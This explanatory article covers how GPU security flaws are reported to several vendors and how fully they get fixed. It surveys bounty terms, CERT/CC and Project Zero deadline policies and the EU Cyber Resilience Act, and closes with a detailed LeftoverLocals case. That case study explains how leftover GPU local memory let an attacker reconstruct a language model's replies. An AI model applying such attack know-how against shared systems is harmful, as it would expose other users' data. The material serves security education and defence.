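# Coordinated disclosure of GPU vulnerabilities: how flaws are reported to several vendors and how fully they are fixed

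## The parts of a GPU system and who can fix each

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. GPUs now do most of the computing for artificial intelligence in data centres, phones and laptops.

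Some GPU security flaws appear in several makers' products at once. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them on a publication date. It is often hard to tell who can fix a GPU flaw because different companies handle different parts of the system. One company designs the processor and another makes the memory chips. A phone maker may adapt the driver, and a cloud provider may run the machine for its customers.

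### How a GPU runs a program

A program that runs on a GPU is called a GPU kernel. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel, the privileged core of Windows or Linux. The computer's main processor, the CPU, copies data to the GPU, launches a GPU kernel and copies the result back. Applications tend to launch many short GPU kernels in a row. In a neural network, each layer may be a separate GPU kernel.

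A GPU consists of compute units, each with many small cores. All the cores can reach global memory, which is large and holds a model's weights. Each compute unit also has a small, very fast local memory that only its own cores share. *LeftoverLocals*, a January 2024 report by the security firm Trail of Bits on a flaw in local memory, gives its typical size as 16 to 64 kilobytes per compute unit. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 units with 64 kilobytes each, or about 5 megabytes in all. Programmers cannot rely on local memory to keep its contents from one GPU kernel to the next, and on some GPUs they cannot assume that anything erases those contents either.

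### The layers, from silicon to cloud

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel design the GPUs in most servers and personal computers. Apple and Qualcomm design their own, mainly for mobile devices and laptops, while Arm and Imagination license designs to other chipmakers. No one can change a chip's circuits after it is sold, and some of the code inside it is also permanent. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of documentation for Linux driver developers, explains that in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations a security processor starts from read-only memory in the GPU before any other firmware may run. A vendor can therefore work around a hardware flaw in firmware or in the driver, change a setting, or correct the design in the next generation of chips. A corrected design doesn't protect people who own older chips. In January 2024 Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors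 contained fixes for LeftoverLocals, but Trail of Bits still found the flaw on an M2 laptop that month.

GPU makers buy their memory chips, mostly from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The memory in NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre GPU analysed in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), sits in the same package as the processor, so an owner cannot swap it. The memory maker can improve only its future chips. On a GPU already in service, the usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. ECC is one of several settings that can be changed on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU without new firmware. The GPU stores the new value and applies it at the next start, so changing a setting still interrupts work.

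Firmware is the software that runs on small control processors inside the device. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, much of it runs on the GPU System Processor, which starts up the GPU and manages its resources. NVIDIA signs this firmware, and the security processor verifies the signature before the firmware runs, so only NVIDIA can supply a replacement.

NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the driver package installs firmware files for each family of GPUs in a folder named after the driver version, so an administrator who updates the driver gets the firmware too. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that NVIDIA has also added these files to the public linux-firmware collection, where the independent Nouveau driver can use them. For phones, Qualcomm supplies its updates to device makers, and owners have to wait for the device makers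 to release them.

The driver is the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. One part runs with high privileges inside the operating system's kernel, and another runs inside each application. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel part but not of the application part, which Gu and colleagues could observe only indirectly. AMD and the open-source project Mesa both write drivers for AMD GPUs, so two machines with the same chip may need fixes from different people. Imagination put its fix for LeftoverLocals into a December 2023 release of its driver development kit, which goes to the firms that build its designs into products. Those firms still had to build and ship their own drivers. Google controls the operating system on Chromebooks, so it could act more directly. It scheduled AMD and Qualcomm mitigations for ChromeOS releases on the day Trail of Bits published.

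Applications reach the driver through a programming interface. NVIDIA writes CUDA, AMD writes ROCm and Apple writes Metal, and each can change its interface in an ordinary software update. The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specifications for OpenCL and Vulkan, but each vendor writes its own implementation, so a change to a specification protects nobody until the vendors implement it. An interface can sometimes protect users from a flaw lower in the system. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the GPU, clears local memory and checks every access to it, and Trail of Bits saw only zeros when it read that memory through WebGPU on vulnerable devices. However, the checks slow programs down and a compiler bug could defeat them, so the firm wanted the flaw fixed lower in the system, for example in the driver.

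In data centres, programs usually run in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host machine's operating-system kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPU. NVIDIA writes the toolkit, which has had flaws of its own, but whoever runs the host has to update it. They also have to update the privileged driver, which all containers on a host share. A customer who rebuilds a container with the newest libraries still uses the old driver until the host's operator updates it.

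A cloud provider controls the host, its firmware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The customer controls what runs inside a virtual machine, which often includes a GPU driver. Both NVIDIA and AMD split their virtualisation software this way. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* describes one driver for the host and another for the guest, or virtual machine. If a fix changes both drivers, the provider and the customer must each install their part.

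### Sharing a GPU

Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and many programs leave them partly idle, so operators put several programs or customers on one GPU. A multi-tenant GPU is one whose users do not trust one another. Isolation should stop one program from reading or altering another's data, and stop a crash in one from bringing down the rest. The Vulkan specification forbids implementations from exposing one process's memory to another where the operating system hides it. Trail of Bits judged that several platforms clearly violated that rule.

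The simplest way for programs to share a GPU is to take turns. A GPU generally runs one GPU kernel to the end before it starts the next, even when the kernels belong to different users, because interrupting a kernel takes time. Other methods run programs at the same time. The comparison below draws on NVIDIA's guide to partitioning, its *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (Kubernetes is software that distributes containers across machines) and its overview of virtual GPUs.

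| Method | How the GPU is shared | Memory protection | Fault isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing in Kubernetes | Containers take turns on the whole GPU | No | No |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Up to 48 programs run together | Yes | No |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Up to seven hardware partitions run side by side | Yes | Yes |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Virtual machines take turns, each with reserved memory | Yes | Yes |
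| MIG-backed virtual GPU | Each virtual machine has its own hardware partition | Yes | Yes |

"Time-slicing" refers to both the weakest arrangement in the table and a much stronger one. The weakest is the Kubernetes method, which only schedules turns, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* warns that it isolates neither memory nor computation. The stronger one is a virtual GPU, which keeps a fixed block of memory for as long as it exists. The "yes" for MPS also calls for some caution, because Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* advises using MPS only for work that can tolerate its limits on memory protection and error containment.

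AMD's counterpart, MxGPU, makes one GPU appear to the computer as several devices and gives each virtual machine its own. Operators can also avoid sharing by passing a whole GPU through to one virtual machine.

Of the methods that divide a GPU among containers, MIG comes with the strongest claim of isolation. NVIDIA says each partition has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) found a gap in that separation on the GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module and moves frequently used data from CPU memory to GPU memory. All partitions share one pool of the hardware counters that trigger these moves. The researchers sent about 8,500 bits per second between partitions by filling the pool from one and watching for delayed moves in another. A related attack used delays in the shared driver to estimate the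 length of the text a language model was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word).

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak was coarse and customers who distrust one another do not share NVLink, the connection between the processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. The leak was coarse, since it revealed which model was running and how long the input was but not the text. Still, a customer who took the isolation claim literally would not have expected even that much to leak. Only NVIDIA can change the counters.

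Another boundary lies between the GPU and the rest of the computer. A GPU can read and write main memory without going through the CPU. A hardware unit called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* lists blocking unauthorised requests among the unit's functions. The operating system has to use the IOMMU for this protection to apply, and Windows has been able to do so for GPUs since Windows 10 version 1803, according to Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation*. An IOMMU protects only main memory, so it cannot stop one program from reading what another has left in the GPU's own local memory.

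### What a flaw can expose

During AI work, GPU memory holds data that other people might want. The largest item is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The memory also holds prompts, replies and the working data that a language model keeps about the conversation so far. Programs that encrypt or sign data on the GPU store their keys there too. Encrypting the memory's contents does not solve the problem, because the GPU cannot compute on encrypted data in the ordinary way. Gu and colleagues point out that even with NVIDIA's confidential computing switched on, code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. Local memory holds smaller pieces of the same material, including model inputs, outputs and weights.

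The flaws that matter most in what follows come in three kinds, and they call for different repairs.

- Leftover data: in LeftoverLocals, one user's GPU kernel could read what another user's had left in local memory.
- Disturbed memory: *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory cells, to gain privileges that the attacking program should not have had.
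- Driver bugs: a driver that fails to check the size of a request may let an ordinary program overwrite the operating system's memory.

A vendor can usually fix a driver bug by changing a few lines of code and issuing an update. Preventing leaks of leftover data requires erasing the memory before anyone else's GPU kernel can run. Memory disturbance errors are the hardest to fix because the weakness is in the physical cells.

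Driver bugs tend to affect only one vendor, while the other two kinds more easily affect several. Clearing local memory after each GPU kernel takes time, and GPU makers long competed on speed in a market where leaks had few serious consequences. NVIDIA and Intel GPUs appeared to clear it anyway when Trail of Bits tested them, but AMD, Apple and Qualcomm had each shipped devices that did not. The flaw came from a design habit these three vendors shared rather than from a common component.

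Rowhammer spreads across competing GPU makers because they buy memory from the same few suppliers. Specifications can also spread a weakness. If a standard doesn't say what happens to old data, several firms can follow it and still leave the data exposed. Trail of Bits knew of no unified security specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and no portable test that would have caught a simple leak. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which handled the report, expected a solution to need hardware makers, library authors, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies, and its public note on the flaw lists them all.

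### The vocabulary of disclosure

CERT/CC is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to many vendors and tracks their responses. Its *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also distinguishes the vendor, which makes or maintains the product, from the deployer, which has to install the update. This distinction matters for GPUs because cloud providers and university computing centres deploy fixes made by other firms. The embargo is the period in which everyone told of the flaw has agreed to keep it private. The default in CERT/CC's *Publication Decision* is 45 days, though the parties can negotiate another length.

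Each publicly disclosed vulnerability normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several vendors' products, has a single number, CVE-2023-4969. Security scanners and patch lists depend on these numbers, and so does the US government's response to vulnerabilities, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in three countries. The CVE record usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which estimates how much damage an attack could do and how easily it could succeed. The score describes the flaw in general, so it doesn't reflect that a leak between users of one GPU matters far more on a multi-tenant server than on a single-user workstation.

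Vendors announce the outcome in a security bulletin, a public page that lists the affected products and what customers should install or change. A bulletin may offer a fix or a mitigation. A fix is a change to hardware, firmware or software that removes the flaw. A mitigation is a setting or practice, such as turning on ECC against Rowhammer, that makes the flaw harder to exploit but leaves it in place. CISA accepts either as an appropriate response, so a vendor can follow good practice and still have a vulnerable product on the market. A partial fix covers only some products or some routes of attack, or is off by default.

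The patch gap is the time between when a component's maker releases a fix and when it is installed on the machines in use. For a licensed GPU design in a phone, the chipmaker and then the phone maker must work on the fix before the owner can install it, and the owner may put off the update.

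## Choosing whom to tell and when to publish

A researcher who finds a GPU flaw can report it directly to each vendor, through a bug bounty (a programme that pays for reports), through a coordinator or to a standards body. The researcher must then decide who else to tell during the embargo and when to publish. These choices affect one another. A bounty's terms may require the researcher to keep the flaw secret until the vendor agrees to publication, and a long embargo becomes harder to keep as more people learn of the flaw.

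Much of the general advice comes from three documents. CERT/CC published *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* in 2017 and is still revising the web edition. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), covers cases with many vendors. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024, sets requirements for vendors rather than researchers. A revision registered in October 2025 would extend it to anyone who practises disclosure, according to the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

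### Reporting to the vendor

Whom to tell depends partly on how the flaw came to be in several products. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) calls a case "vertical" when many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor writes the fix and the others build it into their products. A bug in Imagination's driver code is vertical, so the report belongs with Imagination. In a "horizontal" case, such as LeftoverLocals, several vendors have made the same mistake separately, and each has to write its own fix.

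CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare and much harder to coordinate. In one such case, it found the same error in more than 23,000 Android apps and dealt with thousands of vendors. A GPU flaw involves far fewer companies, but each GPU maker may have its own chain of phone and computer makers and cloud providers waiting for its fix.

Reporting directly puts the researcher in touch with the people who will write the fix. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, works this way. In its public answers on disclosure policy, Google Project Zero (2019) describes suggesting patches and reviewing vendors' drafts, some of which were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. The drawback in a horizontal case is that one researcher has to run several private conversations at once, and each vendor may ask for a different publication date.

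NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all take reports through Intigriti, a commercial bug-bounty platform. The table summarises NVIDIA's terms for its unpaid disclosure programme and its bounty, AMD's terms as of April 2026, and Intel's terms.

| Programme | Products covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA disclosure programme | All NVIDIA products and services | None |
| NVIDIA bug bounty | Container Toolkit and parts of the CUDA Toolkit | $150 to $15,000 |
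| AMD bug bounty | Listed processors, the Radeon RX 9000 series and one software tool | $500 to $30,000 |
| Intel bug bounty | Intel products | $250 to $5,000 in the lowest tier |

AMD's and NVIDIA's bug bounties do not cover the hardware that matters most for AI. AMD's list of eligible products includes its RX 9000 gaming cards but not Instinct, its line of data-centre accelerators. NVIDIA pays for flaws in two software packages but not for flaws in the GPU itself. AMD also excludes flaws that originate in third-party components, which could rule out a Rowhammer weakness in memory chips it bought from another company.

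All four programmes forbid researchers to disclose a flaw without the vendor's written consent. This rule makes sense for a flaw in one company's product but causes difficulty when competitors share the flaw. Intel's terms bar researchers from discussing a flaw with anyone Intel has not authorised. Read literally, those terms would require a researcher who reports a shared flaw to Intel first to get Intel's permission before warning AMD. It is safer to settle in writing who else will hear of the flaw, and when, before accepting any vendor's terms.

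Apple, Qualcomm and Arm have their own product-security teams. Apple takes reports through its website and pays bounties only if the researcher stays silent until Apple has published its advisory.

Vendors' response times also limit how researchers can plan publication. In April 2026 AMD's programme page listed average times of up to two weeks for a first response and more than three weeks for a decision. NVIDIA's unpaid programme took up to three weeks to respond. A researcher working to a 45-day embargo could spend half of it waiting to learn whether the vendor accepts that there is a flaw.

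### The AMD auto-updater dispute

A 2026 case shows how a bounty programme can go wrong. It did not involve a GPU flaw, but the report went through the channel that AMD uses for its GPUs. On 27 January a researcher known as MrBruh found that AMD's automatic updater downloaded programs over an unencrypted connection and ran them without checking who had signed them. Someone able to interfere with the connection could substitute a malicious program, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack.

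*The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix* is MrBruh's account of reporting a remote code execution (RCE) flaw, which lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine. MrBruh reported the flaw on 6 February. Intigriti, which first screens AMD's reports, closed it as out of scope the same day, and MrBruh published. The post drew wide attention. A day later, AMD's own security team wrote that it was still reviewing the report and asked MrBruh to take the post down because it appeared to break the programme's terms.

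MrBruh agreed. AMD then promised a fix, a CVE number and public credit. It offered no payment, because the flaw affected optional tools and required a man-in-the-middle attack. It also asked for a longer embargo than the usual 90 days, saying that more of its tools were affected and needed new releases. After 87 days, MrBruh announced a plan to publish on day 100. AMD replied that one release was still outstanding and that its customers wanted time to review the fixes. Two days later, it accepted 9 June as the publication date.

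AMD released the corrected version of Ryzen Master, a tool for tuning its processors, on 13 March, five weeks after the report, and corrected versions of the other two tools on 12 May and 29 May, according to its bulletin (AMD, 2026). Some coverage instead gave the fix time as 124 days, which is MrBruh's count from report to publication. AMD had grounds for asking for more time, since publication at day 90 would have made the flaw public while two of the tools had no fix. But Ryzen Master users waited almost three months after the fix for AMD to explain, in the bulletin, why they should install it.

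AMD and MrBruh disagree about whether the flaw was fully fixed. AMD told MrBruh that the updater now used encrypted connections and verified signatures. MrBruh confirmed the encryption but found only a CRC-32 check, which detects accidental damage but does not stop deliberate forgery. AMD's bulletin describes the flaw as unencrypted transport without signature verification, so if MrBruh is right, AMD fixed the encryption but not the signature verification.

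MrBruh estimated the lost bounty at about $10,000. AMD scored the flaw at 7.7, and at April 2026 rates the bounty for a software flaw with that score was $5,000. AMD's refusal to pay was also consistent with its older terms, which in September 2025 offered rewards for flaws in drivers and other software "required to operate" eligible products, because the updater was part of AMD's optional tools.

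The harder question was whether AMD could reject a report and still forbid the researcher to disclose it. TechSpot, citing the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus, reported that AMD had accused MrBruh of breaking a rule that did not yet exist and changed its rules afterwards. Two dated copies of the terms partly support this. The September 2025 copy already barred researchers from disclosing any vulnerability information without AMD's consent. By April 2026, AMD had added that the ban applied "even if the report is deemed ineligible for bounty or is out of scope". AMD therefore had a rule to cite when it objected in February, but the old wording did not make clear whether it applied to someone whose report the programme had already closed. The two copies do not show whether AMD made the change before or after MrBruh's post.

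By contrast, Project Zero's rule is to publish the details of a flaw when the vendor declines to fix it, along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team says vendors have examined its reports more carefully as a result. Under AMD's current terms, bounty participants do not have the option to publish when the company declines to fix a flaw.

### Coordinators and standards bodies

A coordinator takes over much of the correspondence. The CERT/CC guide suggests involving one when the reporter is inexperienced or short of time, when there are several vendors, or when the parties are in dispute. A shared GPU flaw usually meets at least one of these conditions.

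As CERT/CC describes the process, its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They may decline even a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact the vendors, set an embargo and help test patches. Where possible, they and the vendor pass the patch privately to companies further down the supply chain. They share a draft of the public note one to two weeks before publication. If a vendor never answers, the staff try to warn the companies that depend on it and then publish.

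CERT/CC can also settle who issues the CVE number. It prefers vendors to issue numbers for flaws in their own products, but will issue one itself when several vendors share a flaw and it is unclear which of them should. A single number helps owners of GPUs from different makers see that several bulletins concern the same problem.

A researcher who submits a report to CERT/CC accepts its final say over what appears on its own site. The researcher still owns the information and may publish it at any time, which no vendor programme in the table allows. The main weakness of this route is that CERT/CC has no power over the vendors beyond persuasion and the prospect of publication. Some vendors may also be ready to release while everyone waits for the rest.

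A standards body such as Khronos is a poor choice for the first report, because the vendors would still have to change their own drivers. Its members include competing GPU makers, so the report might also reach many people before any vendor had started on a fix. Involving Khronos makes more sense when the wording of a specification contributed to the flaw. The specification can then be corrected more slowly, alongside the vendors' patches.

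### Who else should know

The vendors that must write a fix need the details, but others could use an early warning too. Before any patch exists, a cloud provider could stop placing customers who distrust one another on the same GPU. GPUBreach and GPUThor, another Rowhammer attack, were both reported to cloud operators. Memory makers can say which of their designs share a weakness and correct it in later ones. Linux distributions, which package the operating system for users, need time to build and test new drivers.

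Researchers may also have reason to tell a vendor whose products have not yet been shown to be affected. A researcher can test only a handful of devices, while a GPU maker can test its whole range and may find the flaw in products the researcher never had. If the vendor finds no flaw, that result is also useful to its customers.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution about a vulnerability, often including vendors whose products are not affected. It may also tell outside experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk.

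Project Zero prefers to tell few parties about a flaw before it is public. It reports to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix, refuses requests from other affected organisations by default, and asks vendors not to share its reports unnecessarily. In its experience, wider sharing under embargo led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Those decisions also raise a question of fairness, because if the largest cloud providers hear of a flaw months before smaller ones, their customers are safer regardless of how well each provider runs its data centres.

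The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws, gives some support to both sides of this argument. Researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in mid-2017, and the companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018. Linux developers had to make some of their changes in public, outsiders guessed the reason, and the news came out on 3 January. CERT/CC and many smaller cloud providers had not heard about the flaws in advance. CERT/CC's first public note advised people to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice. The leak shows the danger of telling many people and keeping a long embargo, but the hurried advice came from leaving out an organisation that the public relied on.

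Open-source GPU drivers pose the same problem. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it is not labelled as a security change, because skilled readers can work out what it fixes. If AMD's Linux driver and a competitor's closed driver shared a flaw, the vendors would therefore need to agree on a date both could meet, or hold back the Linux patch until both were ready. FIRST advises responding quickly to early disclosure, according to CERT/CC's summary. In practice, the group should agree beforehand who will publish what if the flaw becomes public early.

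### Two deadline policies

CERT/CC has used a 45-day deadline since 9 October 2000, when it announced that it would publish flaws whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its current policy keeps this rule. Google Project Zero allows 90 days for a fix and, since 2021, a further 30 for people to install it. Willis (2021), announcing that change for the team, listed its goals as faster patches, more thorough patches and wider installation. The details below come from CERT/CC's policy and Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

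| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| No fix by the deadline | Publishes after 45 days | Publishes after 90 days |
| Fix released in time | Publishes on the agreed date | Publishes 30 days after the fix |
| Fix expected slightly late | Can negotiate another date | May allow 14 more days, then publishes on day 120 |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Likely to publish sooner | Allows 7 days, with a possible 3 more |
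| Change to a standard or core system component | Extends the schedule | Has no separate rule |

If a vendor releases a fix on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 77. It applies the same policy to hardware and software, though it acknowledges that hardware makers can find it very difficult to fix flaws in time. By its own count, it has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, for Meltdown and Spectre, brought the total to 216 days.

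In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that fixes were being delayed between the company that wrote them and the companies that had to ship them, especially fixes for chips and their drivers. A phone maker that sees an announcement about its supplier's GPU can ask the supplier about it and set aside time to release the fix.

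Willis expected more public attention to unfixed flaws but no material help to attackers, since everyone already knows that complex software contains vulnerabilities. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. An announcement tells attackers where a skilled team has just found a flaw. A broad name such as "Radeon" gives them little information, but a narrower product name would give them more.

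The trial was still running in November 2026 and has produced rare public figures on GPU repairs. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six GPU flaws reported and fixed that year. Four in Imagination's PowerVR designs took 84, 84, 87 and 101 days to fix, and two in Samsung's Xclipse took 89 and 94. A flaw in AMD's Radeon, reported on 9 October, was still open. All six fixes came within 90 days or the 14-day extension, but none would have met CERT/CC's 45-day limit. These times run only until the GPU maker's repair, not until the fix reached users' phones. For all six, the first user device known to have the fix was listed as "Unknown".

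### A fixed deadline or the slowest vendor's date

Project Zero bases its case for a fixed deadline largely on experience. For more than a decade its researchers had tried other approaches, including letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline in February 2015. Of the 1,927 reports it counted from then until July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Only the remaining 60, about 3 percent, became public without a patch.

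These figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but they don't prove that deadlines make products safer overall. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for other people's reports. It argues that if more researchers set deadlines, vendors would have to rank flaws by their impact and hire enough staff to fix them.

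Google Project Zero could publish when a vendor was late, but that did not ensure that even Google, which runs the team, would be on time. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* records 199 to 201 days for three flaws in BigWave, a video component in Google's Pixel phones. Five of the six overdue reports on the November 2026 list concerned Google's Pixel or Android products.

A slow repair is harmful mainly because attackers may find the same flaw independently. Project Zero has seen enough flaws found twice to assume that others may know of the ones it reports. CERT/CC describes documented cases of independent discovery as relatively rare. Both can be right, because attackers have no reason to document what they find, so nobody can say how much danger a month of delay adds.

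An obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually discloses only one link in a chain of flaws, that turning it into a working attack takes skill, and that a patch tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This reply is weaker for GPUs. An attacker whose program can read another user's leftover data gains something useful without a chain of further flaws, and a complete repair for a weakness in memory cells may have to wait for new hardware. Project Zero itself notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws.

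Waiting for the slowest vendor would avoid exposing that vendor's customers, but it puts other vendors' customers at risk. A vendor that is ready early must either hold back its fix, which leaves its customers vulnerable because of a competitor's delay, or release it quietly, in which case attackers may study the patch while customers see no reason to install it quickly. An open-ended wait also gives the slowest vendor control over the date and little reason to speed up.

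A fixed deadline that can be extended for a stated reason seems the best compromise. Project Zero extends its deadline only if the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days. For a flaw shared by several GPU makers, a researcher could likewise ask any company that wants more time for a release date, a list of affected products and a mitigation customers can use in the meantime. An extension makes much more sense if it will put a repair on many machines than if the company only wants to continue its review.

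GPU.zip, a September 2023 paper by researchers from four American universities, showed that many GPUs compress graphical data automatically, even when software doesn't request it. Because the amount of compression depends on the image, a malicious web page could use the side effects of compression to reconstruct parts of another site displayed inside the page. In March 2023 the researchers told AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, as well as Google, which makes the Chrome browser. Six months later, no GPU maker had committed to a patch and Google was still deciding what to do. Intel and Qualcomm said the problem was in other companies' software.

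The vendors had twice Project Zero's 90 days, so a short deadline cannot explain the lack of fixes, and the prospect of publication didn't prompt any either. The companies disagreed about who was responsible, since GPU makers could expect the browser to prevent the attack, but the compression happened in their hardware. In such a dispute, the researcher gains little by waiting once the vendors have refused. Publication at least let website owners protect themselves by forbidding other sites to display their pages.

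### Reporting duties under EU law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, adds legal deadlines to the dates discussed so far, most of which are set by policy or agreement. It covers companies that sell hardware or software in the EU, including components sold separately, such as graphics cards. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and extend to products already on the market.

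A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national computer-security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They do not have to be public, but the national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold. More government bodies could therefore learn of an embargoed vulnerability at short notice. The team may delay sharing on security grounds, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

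These duties cover a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The Act's preamble also excludes flaws found through good-faith research. A laboratory demonstration like LeftoverLocals or GPUBreach therefore does not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, however serious the result. Manufacturers and researchers may report such flaws voluntarily.

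The obligations in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that matter more for unexploited flaws apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and must deal with vulnerabilities without delay. A company that finds a flaw in a component made by someone else must report it to that component's maker, so a GPU maker that finds a weakness in the memory it buys will be legally required to tell the memory supplier. The Act sets no fixed deadline for completing repairs, so researchers and vendors will still have to negotiate the publication date.

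## A worked case: reporting LeftoverLocals to seven vendors

Tyler Sorensen, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found LeftoverLocals in the summer of 2023, the same summer Sorensen became a security researcher at Trail of Bits. In September Trail of Bits reported it through CERT/CC to seven companies that design GPUs: AMD, Apple, Arm, Imagination, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. When the firm disclosed the flaw publicly on 16 January 2024, four of the seven were known to have vulnerable products, and AMD, Apple and Qualcomm still had unfixed products.

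### What the flaw exposed

On vulnerable GPUs, nothing reliably erased local memory between one user's GPU kernel and the next user's. To read what was left there, an attacker had to run a program on the same machine while the victim was using the GPU. The program did not normally need administrator rights, because ordinary applications are allowed to use OpenCL, Vulkan and Metal. Trail of Bits needed fewer than ten lines of GPU code to copy the memory and judged that an amateur could do the same. Nothing detected or logged reads of leftover memory, so victims had little chance of noticing an attack, and nobody could search old records for earlier ones.

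The firm measured the leak on AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card. Each run of its reading program recovered about 5.5 megabytes, all the local memory on the card. In the demonstration, the victim was chatting with a 7-billion-parameter language model in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running such models. The model has 33 layers, and the attacker could copy local memory after each one, so each query leaked about 181 megabytes.

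That is a small part of what the GPU handles, since the data for a single layer can run to hundreds of megabytes. It was still enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer, for two reasons. The first was that the victim used a public model. About 80 of the 181 megabytes were weights, which let the attacker recognise the model and download a complete copy.

The other reason was the shape of the model's last layer, which chooses the next token. It multiplies a 32,001-by-4,096 table of weights by a list of 4,096 numbers that depends on the conversation. The table was far too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker already had it in the downloaded copy. The list was small enough to fit in local memory, so the attacker could take all of it, do the same multiplication and get the same token. Repeating this for each token reconstructed the model's reply.

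The copy was readable, but some tokens appeared twice and others were missing. Sometimes a related word replaced the right one, as when "Facebook" appeared in a text that named other technology companies. The researchers had also made their task easier by replacing llama.cpp's multiplication routine with one that kept the whole list in local memory. They said that a more complicated calculation would have achieved the same result with the original routine. The demonstration therefore proves that the card leaked and that a leak of this size can reveal a conversation. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could have eavesdropped on unmodified llama.cpp in 2023 with as little effort. Someone running a private model would also have been harder to eavesdrop on, because the attacker could not have downloaded the table.

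Trail of Bits reproduced the leak on Linux servers with several users, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between containers. Phones were harder to attack because a malicious app generally could not use the GPU in the background. The malicious app had to share the screen with the victim's app, or the user had to switch quickly between the two.

The firm was less sure about cloud computing. It thought AWS and Microsoft's Azure were unlikely to put two customers on one GPU, and it expected virtual GPUs, including AMD's MxGPU, to keep their local memory separate. But it said it had no conclusive evidence, because providers disclose so little about these systems. Its caution was justified, as AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, now lists mitigations for leaks between virtual machines on two data-centre accelerators, the Instinct MI210 and MI300X.

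Clearing local memory prevents the leak only if it happens before another program can read the data. Mesa's driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory after each GPU kernel, but it used a second kernel to do so. An attacker's kernel could be queued between the original kernel and the clearing one and read the data first. Two of the AMD GPUs on which Trail of Bits saw the leak were running Mesa. Checking only whether the driver cleared local memory would have missed the leak on those machines.

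### The test and its limits

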